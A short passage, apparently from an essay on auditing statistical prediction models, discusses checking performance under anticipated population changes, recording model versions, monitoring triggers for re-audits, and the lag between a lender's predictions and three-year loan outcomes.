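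Cherian and Candès extend their method to certain changes in the population, so an auditor can check in advance how the model would perform under them. This helps only with changes the auditor has thought of. Huang and Hooker recommend recording the date and model version of every quote. Their remedies for a model that fails include monitoring with a set trigger for a new audit. Tang and colleagues' more sensitive tests would suit such monitoring, with a formal audit after each alarm.

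The lender can monitor mean predictions every month because it has each prediction as soon as the person applies. It learns the final outcome of a three-year loan up to three years later, so an audit of completed loans describes people who applied three years ago.
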